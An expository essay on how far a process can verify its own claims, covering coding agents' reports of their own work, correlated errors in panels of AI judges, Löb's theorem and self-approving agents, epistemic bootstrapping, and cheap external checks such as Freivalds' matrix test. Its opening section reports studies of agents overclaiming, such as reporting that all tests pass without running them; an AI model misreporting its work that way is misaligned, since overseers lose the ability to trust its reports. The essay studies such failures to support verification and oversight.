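# Self-verification and the checking of autonomous agents' accounts of their own actions

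## What it takes for a check to tell us anything

In self-verification, the process that produced a claim also checks it. People do this when they add up a column of figures twice, and AI systems do it when they review their own answers or write up their own work. How far anyone can rely on it has become a practical question, because AI systems now carry out long tasks alone, and often their own write-up is the only account anyone reads.

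Ludwig Wittgenstein described the basic difficulty in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone is unsure when a train leaves and checks the time by recalling a page of the timetable. The remembered page helps only if it is correct, and he can test it only against other memories. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its story is true. "Justification consists in appealing to something independent", he writes, and another copy is not independent of the first.

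A check can expose only the errors that it does not share. If a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8 in one copy of a newspaper, a second copy will show it, but no number of copies will show that the reporter got the story wrong, since they were all printed from the same text.

### Claims, accounts and two different questions

Here, a claim is any statement a process outputs, about the world or its own actions, that can be true or false. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task with little or no human direction. For example, it might read files, edit a program and run commands for an hour. The agent's account is its final message about what it did, what it found and what it left undone.

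The transcript and the system state also remain once the agent stops. The transcript is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, sometimes with its written reasoning. The system state is the actual condition of the files, databases or machines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

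Who wrote each part of the transcript also matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that an agent writes its plan and final report but not the log of its tool calls, which the software running the agent records as each call happens.

Whether an answer is right and whether the agent did what it says it did are separate questions, and either can be true without the other. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. It had made the edit, but the routine it relied on discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the same errors came back when the developer restarted the server. Checking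 the log of the agent's actions would have confirmed the edit without revealing the failure.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the opposite case. An agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, without running them. The tests may well have passed, but the agent had not checked. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's final report is not a reliable proxy for what it did. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can also leave a task unfinished and describe it accurately.

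Either question can be answered with a self-check or an external check. In a self-check, the process that produced the claim, or another run of the same model, also judges it. In an external check, the result depends on something else. An agent that runs a compiler is making an external check, even though the agent started it, because the compiler rejects invalid code however confident the agent is. If an agent runs tests it wrote itself, the check is less external than it looks, because the tests may contain the same misunderstanding they are meant to expose.

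### What a passed check is worth

Three numbers settle how much a passed check should raise anyone's confidence. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true before any checking, *t* the share of true claims that the check accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, the share of false claims that it accepts. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

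Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are true (*p* = 0.6) and a check accepts 95% of the true ones (*t* = 0.95), so 570 true claims pass. If the check also accepts 20% of the false claims (*f* = 0.2), 80 of those pass, and 570 of the 650 accepted claims are true, or about 0.88. The increase over the original 0.6 is the verifier gain. If *f* is 0.7, 280 false claims pass and the share of accepted claims that are true drops to about 0.67. If *f* equals *t*, the share is 0.6 again, so acceptance gives no information about whether a claim is true, even though the check accepts 95% of the true claims. A coin toss, with *t* and *f* both at 0.5, would also leave the share at 0.6.

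Before the check, the odds that a claim is true are 3 to 2. A pass multiplies these odds by *t*/*f*, which is 4.75 when *f* is 0.2, about 1.36 when *f* is 0.7, and 1 when the two rates are equal. A checker with a high *t* can look impressive even when this ratio is close to 1 and a pass barely changes the odds.

The same expression limits how much extra computation can help. A common way to improve an AI system is to generate many candidate answers and submit one that a checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, for a given problem, drawing more candidates raises the chance of submitting a right answer towards the value of this expression but never above it.

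Measured rates vary a good deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language model, checking answers to a standard set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. With *p* at 0.6, an answer it accepts has about a 0.79 probability of being correct. A stricter checker, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones, which raises that probability to about 0.98. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions of right ones and may have been easy to spot. Still, a checker that rejects two in five correct answers can give far better assurance than one that rarely rejects anything, as long as its users can tolerate the rejections.

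The starting share *p* of true claims matters as much as the checker. With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, a claim that passes has a 0.98 probability of being true if *p* is 0.9, but only 0.54 if *p* is 0.2. The worked example's *p* of 0.6 is realistic. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, and none in the other 63%.

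When errors are rare, a check's alarms are less reliable than its passes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, estimates that when about 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent checker it tested are actually invented.

A checker's false acceptance rate, *f*, depends on what the false claims look like, and so on what produced them. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The same checker's *f* therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes looked more like right answers. Self-checks raise a similar concern, because whatever made a false claim seem right to a model when it wrote the claim may make it seem right again on review.

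A check of an agent's account can add little information even when it relies on a record that the agent did not write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported each of a set of agents' claims, then judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They found 36 supported and 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 29 of the 36 and 37 of the 63, so its approval raised the chance that a claim was supported only from 36% to 44%. These percentages do not apply to agents' claims in general, because the sample was balanced across the model's verdicts and included only claims that simple matching rules could not settle.

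### What a second check adds

Suppose the claims that pass a check with *f* = 0.2 are put through a second check with the same rates. If the two checks err independently, 16 of the 80 false claims that passed the first will also pass the second, along with about 542 of the 570 true ones. A claim that passes both has a probability of about 0.97 of being true.

If the second check repeats the first one's errors exactly, all 80 false claims and all 570 true ones pass again, and the figure stays at 0.88. Even a hundred such checks wouldn't change it, because their agreement is certain in advance, like that of copies of the same newspaper.

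Most real pairs of checks fall between the two cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both checkers accept as

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two false acceptance rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the checkers' errors on false claims. With both rates at 0.2, the result is 0.04 for independent errors and 0.2 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.25, which is the average they measured for the written verdicts of pairs of language models, gives 0.08. Double acceptance of a false claim is then twice as common as independence would predict, and two passes are worth about 0.94 instead of 0.97.

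A shared error is a mistake that both the producer and the checker make. It is dangerous because nothing looks wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that is accepted by both the model proposing a proof and the model checking it. The proof passes even though both models have carried out their tasks.

People use panels of AI judges in the hope that combining many judgments will cancel out such errors. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which holds that if each voter is right more often than not and they vote independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this by asking nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another and comparing their answers with the majority view of 100 people.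 When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People themselves disagree on some of the items, so "right" is less clear-cut here than in arithmetic, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Kohli uses the correlation to calculate the number of effective votes, $k/(1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi})$, where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 amount to about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, got a similar result with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which amounted to about 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed each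 of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it has far fewer effective votes than judges.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the shared mistake won the vote.

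Repeated checking can even lower the value of a pass. Suppose a quarter of false claims are so plausible that a judge accepts each one four times in five, while the rest are never accepted. A single judge then has the same *f* of 0.2 as before. The majority of a very large panel would accept every plausible false claim, raising *f* to 0.25. Even if the majority also accepts every true claim, the value of a pass falls from 0.88 to 0.86. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the value of a pass exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, and finds that real AI judges meet this condition on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of hard science questions. On the mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about one in seven would have been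 accepted by that many judges.

The independence of errors matters more than the number of checks, but it is harder to achieve than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models share a developer, which suggests choosing a checker from another company. But it also found that mistakes overlap more as models become more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations as checkers. When they paired models from different families, the correlation between the checkers' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. A checker with unusual errors is little help if it makes many of them, and in their data each checker's accuracy mattered more than its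 model family.

Comparing two checkers' verdicts will reveal some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both checkers a statement and its opposite, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, their verdicts look the same as if they had agreed on the true one, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases. On three of the four datasets they tested, between 8% and 37% of what two models' written verdicts jointly accepted was false, and contradictions of this kind could certify only 2% to 11%. Finding the rest requires a source of information other than the checkers.

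Ways of checking an AI system's claims differ in how independent they are of the system. The least independent is the model's review of its own answer, since it relies on the same training and often the same text. Some mathematical answers come with a certificate, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can confirm with a short calculation, however the model found them. When an agent works on a computer, a test of the system state can examine the files or the database directly instead of relying on the agent's account. A second model can read the transcript for evidence of what the agent did, though it may share the agent's blind spots and it depends on whoever kept the record. The most independent checks come from investigators outside the organisation that ran the agent, who may have to establish whether the records are complete before using them to check anything else.

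## What logic and epistemology say about vouching for oneself

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Reid had in mind the attempt to prove by reasoning that reasoning is reliable. An honest man and a liar both answer yes, so *t* and *f* are both 1 and the answer carries no information about his honesty.

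The man in Reid's example vouches for himself in general, not for one claim. If a process could do that credibly, nobody would need to check its claims one at a time. Logicians have proved how far a formal system can be used to establish its own reliability, and philosophers still argue about how far eyesight, memory and measuring instruments can be shown reliable by their own results.

### Löb's theorem

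A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. Because formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, any theory *T* that contains enough arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □*P* for "*P* is provable in *T*".

Anyone who trusts *T* believes □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*: if *T* proves it, it is true. It would be reassuring if *T* could prove this too. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only where the reassurance is superfluous:

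$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

Here ⊢ means "proves". In words, if *T* proves "if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*. So if *T* cannot prove a conjecture, it also cannot prove that the conjecture is true if it is provable in *T*.

The argument uses three facts about provability. Whenever *T* proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. *T* also proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*) and □*A* → □□*A*. A technique for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*, which roughly means "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". The rest of the argument takes four steps.

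1. *L* implies □*L* → *P*, so by the first two facts *T* proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*). By the third, □*L* already gives □□*L*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
2. By assumption *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so it proves □*L* → *P*.
3. That last statement is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore □*L*.
4. From □*L* and □*L* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

The argument uses the self-endorsement only at step 2, but that is enough to prove *P* without any other assumption. A theory that endorsed all of its own proofs would therefore prove every statement, true or false.

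### Why a theory's proof of its own consistency is no comfort

Let *P* be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "*T* does not prove 0 = 1", which is the statement that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves this statement, then *T* proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

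Gödel published the second incompleteness theorem in 1931, long before Löb's result, and reached it by another route. His first theorem gives a sentence *G* that *T* cannot prove if *T* is consistent. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem comes from carrying out part of that argument inside *T*, which proves "if *T* is consistent, then *G*" in *T*. If *T* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which no consistent *T* can do.

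The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states that the system cannot prove its consistency, assuming that it is consistent. The assumption is needed because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement it can express, including the statement that it is consistent.

So even without Gödel's theorem, such a proof would have been poor evidence of consistency, because every inconsistent theory would have one. With the theorem, it is evidence of inconsistency, because no consistent theory strong enough for the theorem to apply can prove its own consistency. For theories of that strength, *t* is therefore 0 and *f* is 1. For example, a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent would show that it is inconsistent.

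The theorem also implies that no weaker part of *T* can prove *T* consistent, because any such proof would also be a proof in *T*. A proof of *T*'s consistency must therefore use at least one principle that *T* lacks. This result undercut David Hilbert's early twentieth-century hope of establishing the consistency of mathematics by elementary methods that nobody disputed.

### What the theorems leave open

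Gerhard Gentzen gave support of that kind for Peano arithmetic in 1936. He proved it consistent in a system that is more restricted in most respects but adds one principle, induction extended beyond the whole numbers up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. Neither system contains the other, so someone who doubts Peano arithmetic can examine a different assumption and may find it easier to accept. One can also add "*T* is consistent" to *T* as an axiom. The stronger theory proves *T* consistent in one line, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts *T*, since it contains all of *T*. It also cannot prove its own consistency.

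Some very weak consistent theories do prove their own consistency. Dan Willard, who first studied these self-verifying theories, built them with subtraction and division as the basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. They can express enough about proofs to state their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Without that fact, the construction of self-referential sentences like *L* fails, so Gödel's argument does not apply. A theory's proof of its own consistency still gives no reason to doubt the theory less, because an inconsistent theory of the same design would prove the same thing about itself.

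Löb's and Gödel's theorems concern proof, but a reasoner can trust itself to a degree without proving anything. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities. They behave like market prices. The defining condition is roughly that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Some trader could exploit any lasting pattern in the algorithm's errors, so no such pattern can persist.

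This condition implies that the algorithm comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, without the usual paradoxes, and to trust its later ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains why such trust requires more than expecting one's probabilities to stay the same on average. A reasoner might give a statement a probability of 0.5, expect its future probability to average 0.5, and still think that its future self will be confident in exactly the cases where the statement is false. The self-trust property rules this out. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that its later probability for a statement will exceed some level, then under that supposition it already gives the statement about that much probability or more. The condition on the later probability has to be slightly blurred, because a sharp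 one would bring the paradoxes back.

This trust comes from outside the algorithm. The algorithm observes a separate process that keeps proving theorems, and those theorems settle the traders' bets. Mathematicians also proved the guarantee from outside, and it covers long-run behavior, not the probability assigned to a particular statement on a given day.

The theorems don't address track records either. Anyone can estimate how often a prover or forecaster will be right by checking its past claims against what turned out to be true. Whether that works depends on who decides which claims were true.

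### An agent that approves its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent might build a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as the agent tiling itself, like a repeating pattern on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how the original agent could be sure its descendants would keep to its goal.

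Their idealised agent acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe, in the sense of serving its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. From the design, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe. To approve the design, it must then infer that the action is safe, which requires □*P* → *P*, where *P* is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons as it does, even a perfect copy.

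An agent that reasons in a theory *T* can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if *T* proves that theory sound. But the successor faces the same restriction and has to build a successor with a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

One response, which appears with the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, is for the parent to require only that its successor act on proofs in *T* and pass the same requirement on. The parent never tries to prove that actions with such proofs are really safe, so it accepts *T* in practice without having justified it. The drawback is that no later generation may improve its logic. Demski's *Understanding Trust* instead sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, and aims to show when an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards.

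The obstacle arises only when the parent approves actions in advance. If the successor supplies its actual proof that an action is safe, the parent can check the proof line by line and accept the conclusion without any general principle about what *T* proves. Proof checkers work this way. The parent must then check a proof for every action, which is the work that general approval was supposed to save.

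### The driver and her fuel gauge

Outside formal systems, people usually defend their trust in a source by pointing to its record. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines what such a record can establish when the source is sense perception. Suppose someone takes a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. To check one of those beliefs, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, since somebody then has to look at the photograph.

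Alston calls the defect in this argument epistemic circularity, because anyone who defended its premises for long enough would have to appeal to the reliability of perception. It differs from the plain circularity of "*p*, therefore *p*", since the premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable. Alston thinks every argument for the reliability of perception probably has this defect, and that arguments for the reliability of memory and reasoning probably do too.

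Jonathan Vogel (2000) used a more everyday example. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no reason to believe it is reliable. Whenever the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right on that occasion. After weeks of this she has a long list of correct readings and no errors, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel argues that something has gone wrong in this reasoning.

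A gauge stuck at half would have a perfect record if its readings were checked only against themselves. A language model would also score 100% if its own answers were used as the answer key.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes are reliable, and the example assumes that her gauge is too. Drawing a conclusion from two justified beliefs seems harmless, as does generalising from many cases. A reliabilist therefore seems committed to saying that she has learned that her gauge is reliable. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and concluded that reliabilism is false because it allows it.

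In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum shows that the problem can arise without the generalisation at the end. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she needs to look only once. The gauge reads full, so she concludes that the tank is full, that the gauge was right this time, and therefore that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the same trouble arises beyond reliabilism, for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before that person knows the source is reliable. He calls this basic knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses an example in which Cohen's son asks whether a table that looks red might be a white one under red lights. Cohen could reply that the table looks red, so it is red, and a red table is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems allowable if looking is enough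 for knowing. But the reply uses the table's appearance to dismiss the possibility that the appearance is misleading, and the boy would be right to want someone to inspect the lamps. Cohen calls what the reply yields easy knowledge, and thinks it is too easily gained to count as knowledge.

### Investigations that cannot go against their subject

Much of this debate appeals to a feeling that bootstrapping is illegitimate. Titelbaum tries to say what is wrong with it, starting from the old idea that an inquiry which could not undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. He defines a no-lose investigation of a statement *p* by three conditions:

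1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing *p*.
2. She knows at the start that, when she finishes, she will have no justification for believing that *p* is false.
3. She knows at the start that, if *p* is true, she will by then have justification for believing it.

His illustration is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests. The stories must be true if the rumour is true, and convincing inventions if it is false. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true. It would still be absurd to say that the stories give the king good reason to believe the rumour, because he ordered them himself and knew beforehand that they would be convincing whether or not the rumour was true.

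Vogel had considered this diagnosis and rejected it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious can never lead them to conclude that they are not, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that this case fails his first condition. Anyone able to carry out the inquiry is already justified in believing that she is conscious, so she never goes from lacking that justification to acquiring it without risk. Roxanne, by contrast, starts without justification for her conclusion.

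Titelbaum also uses the definition to show what would prevent such investigations. Suppose an investigator can always tell when she lacks justification for a statement. If she ended her inquiry without justification for *p*, she would notice, and since she knows that a true *p* would have given her some, she could conclude that *p* is false. The second condition rules that out, so she must end up with justification for *p* whatever the facts are. But she could have worked that out beforehand, and if she was entitled to expect good reason to believe *p*, she already had good reason to believe it, which contradicts the first condition. An inquiry is therefore never a no-lose investigation if she can tell when it has failed to give her justification for *p*. Titelbaum tentatively suggests that this may be part of what people mean by an "independent" check, a word that the literature on bootstrapping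 seldom explains.

He has to make Roxanne's case slightly artificial for it to hold. Her brother drives the car or adds fuel every day before she looks, so she can't use the sequence of readings to check the gauge. Without the brother, she could tell the gauge was faulty if it jumped from a quarter to full overnight in a locked garage. Alvin Goldman similarly pointed out that if vision failed at random, it would produce a mass of conflicting beliefs, and people would notice. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* accordingly distinguishes a witness who merely says he is reliable from one who gives a rich body of testimony, which a critical listener can use to judge him.

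A source's outputs can thus be evidence that it is unreliable when they conflict with one another or with something already known. Gorbett and colleagues obtained this kind of evidence by giving two checkers a statement and its opposite. Such evidence exposes erratic faults much better than steady ones. For example, a gauge that always reads slightly high gives readings as consistent with one another as those of an accurate gauge.

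### The reliabilist reply

The reliabilist can answer that denying basic knowledge is worse than allowing bootstrapping. A small child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, though she has never thought about whether eyesight is reliable. If she had to establish its reliability first, she would know nothing. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that philosophers who avoid bootstrapping by denying basic knowledge make knowing too intellectually demanding.

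Alston adds that the demand for prior justification has no natural stopping point. Suppose seeing a tree justifies the belief that a tree is there only if one also has a justified belief that seeing is reliable. Then one can fairly ask why seeing plus that second belief should be enough, without a third justified belief that this combination is reliable. The demand has to stop somewhere, and Alston sees no reason not to stop at the first step and accept that seeing the tree is enough to justify the belief.

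The same difficulty applies to knowledge in general. Suppose people must know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, and must know that some of its outputs are true before they can know that it is reliable. They would then need a second source to confirm those outputs, and a third to confirm the second. Because people have only a few sources, they would soon have to return to one already used, and would end up knowing nothing. James Van Cleve (2003) concluded that we must choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and preferred easy knowledge.

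Attempts to find a third option have met objections. One proposal is that beliefs support each other as a system, so that Roxanne gains knowledge of the readings and of the gauge at the same time. Van Cleve objects that her reasoning would be exactly the same and only the timing of her knowledge would change. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception, though not fuel gauges, without first having evidence that they are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may show it is sensible to trust basic sources, since the alternative is paralysis, but that it gives no reason to think they are reliable.

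Michael Bergmann (2004) thinks a circular argument can be benign when no doubt has arisen about the source of the beliefs it relies on. But if someone has a reason to doubt her colour vision, the doubt undermines every belief she has formed by it, and she cannot restore those beliefs by citing them. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends reliabilism differently, arguing that fairly modest restrictions on Roxanne's style of reasoning would block the objection without ruling out all such reasoning.

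Together, these replies make it plausible that people know a great deal through sources they have never checked, and that no one could check all of their sources at once. Alston held that a circular track-record argument can justify the belief that a source is reliable, provided that the source is in fact reliable and that perceptual beliefs can be justified without first showing that perception is reliable.

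But they offer little to someone who does not yet know whether a source is reliable. Suppose two drivers follow Roxanne's procedure, one with a good gauge and one with a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high over the range in which they drive. Both notebooks show a perfect record. According to the reliabilist, the first driver has knowledge and the second does not, and that may well be right. But neither driver can use this to work out which one she is, and neither could a mechanic who had only the notebooks.

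Alston conceded as much in a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that saying perception can be shown reliable if it is reliable is "to offer a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. People who ask about reliability want to separate the sources they can trust from those they can't, and a conditional that is true of both doesn't help them do that. Bergmann's distinction leads to the same conclusion, because his benign cases are those in which nobody has a doubt. A circular argument therefore stops working once someone has a serious reason to ask.

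Roxanne remains a hard case for him because she has no particular doubt about her gauge and merely doesn't know whether it is reliable. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate itself. On that view, the trouble begins earlier, when she relies on an unvetted gauge to tell how much fuel she has. This diagnosis seems more useful for deciding what to rely on. Readings that are not yet good enough for planning a journey are not good enough for evaluating the gauge either.

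A dipstick would help her check the gauge, which she had no reason to believe. A fault in the gauge does not change the level on the stick, so the stick can come out half dry while the gauge reads full. She still has to trust her eyes to read it, and on Alston's argument she will always have to trust something she has not checked, but she no longer has to rely on the gauge alone.

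## Answers that come with a cheap check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some patience, but once someone proposes 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms them. The person checking can ignore where the numbers came from, because their source doesn't affect the multiplication. When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, people can safely use a process they have no reason to trust.

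### A matrix product and a few coin tosses

Matrix multiplication doesn't look like such a case. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the obvious way to check the product of two matrices is to multiply them again. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. Suppose a program receives *A* and *B* and returns *C* as their product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

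Suppose *C* is claimed to be the product of matrices *A* and *B*, but one entry is 9 when it should be 8. The checker can test *C* without being given the correct entry. For each column of *C*, it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability to form a vector *r*, then compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is the true product, the two results are always equal.

Suppose the coins give *r* = (1, 1). Then *Br* = (2, 3) and *A*(*Br*) = (8, 18), but *Cr* = (8, 19), so *C* is certainly wrong. If the coins give (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the check misses the error, because the zero cancels the second column of *C*, where the error is. Two of the four equally likely vectors expose the error.

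A wrong product of any size passes a trial at most half the time. If an entry of *C* is wrong, then once the coins for all the other columns have landed, the gap between the two sides in that entry's row has one value if the remaining coin gives 0 and a different value if it gives 1. At most one of those values can be zero, and the product passes only if the gap is zero. With *k* fresh vectors, a wrong product passes every trial with probability at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

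Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. Each trial takes at most about three million, so 20 trials take about 6% as many.

The test accepts every correct product, and its false acceptance rate is at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> for every incorrect one. Language models that judge answers have no such guarantee, and the checker that Gupta and Joshi cite did much worse when a stronger model had written the wrong answers. Repeating the test reliably lowers the false acceptance rate because the coin tosses make each trial independent. The guarantee requires only that the program commit to *C* before anyone tosses the coins. If the program had access to *r* = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put anything in the second column without affecting the result.

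### Checking a program by running it

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, a paper they first presented in 1989, define a program checker in general terms. It is a randomised procedure that receives a program *P*, an input *x* and a number *k*, and it may run *P* on any other inputs it likes. It has to meet two conditions:

1. If *P* is correct on every input, the checker passes it with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.
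2. If *P*'s answer on *x* is wrong, the checker reports a bug with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *P* is right about *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The definition also requires the checker to do much less work than *P* does, counting each run of *P* as one step, so the checker cannot solve the problem again in the same way and make the same mistakes.

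It is surprising that the checker may run *P*, since *P* is the program being checked. Blum and Kannan show how this can help when the problem is to decide whether two networks, *G* and *H*, are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose *P* outputs "not isomorphic". The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels at random, and runs *P* to test whether the shuffled network is isomorphic to *G*.

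If *P* is a correct program, it answers yes whenever the coin chose *G* and no whenever it chose *H*. But if *G* and *H* are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other, so *P* can match the coin only by luck, half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds with the false answer that they are not isomorphic is less than one in a million. When *P* instead answers that the networks are isomorphic, the checker asks it further questions to build a matching of their points, which the checker can confirm line by line.

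So a process's own answers can expose its errors. Roxanne's notebook could not expose errors in her fuel gauge, because she assumed that each reading was true before using it. The network checker never assumes that any of *P*'s answers is true. It chooses questions for which a program that is wrong about *G* and *H* would have to guess the result of a hidden coin flip. Rerunning *P* on the original question would not help, since most programs would just repeat the answer.

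Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea in 1990 to testing a program as a whole. Suppose a program *P* should multiply its input by 3 and return the remainder after division by 101. The correct function is additive, so its value at *x* + *y* is the sum of its values at *x* and *y*, with all sums taken as remainders. A tester can check whether *P* follows this rule for randomly chosen *x* and *y*. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that passes often enough must agree with some additive function on most inputs.

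A program can pass this test and still compute the wrong additive function. If it should multiply by 3 but always multiplies by 4, it will pass every time. The tester also needs to know separately that the answer should go up by 3 whenever the input goes up by 1. Comparing *P*(*r* + 1) − *P*(*r*) with 3 at a few random points then exposes the fault.

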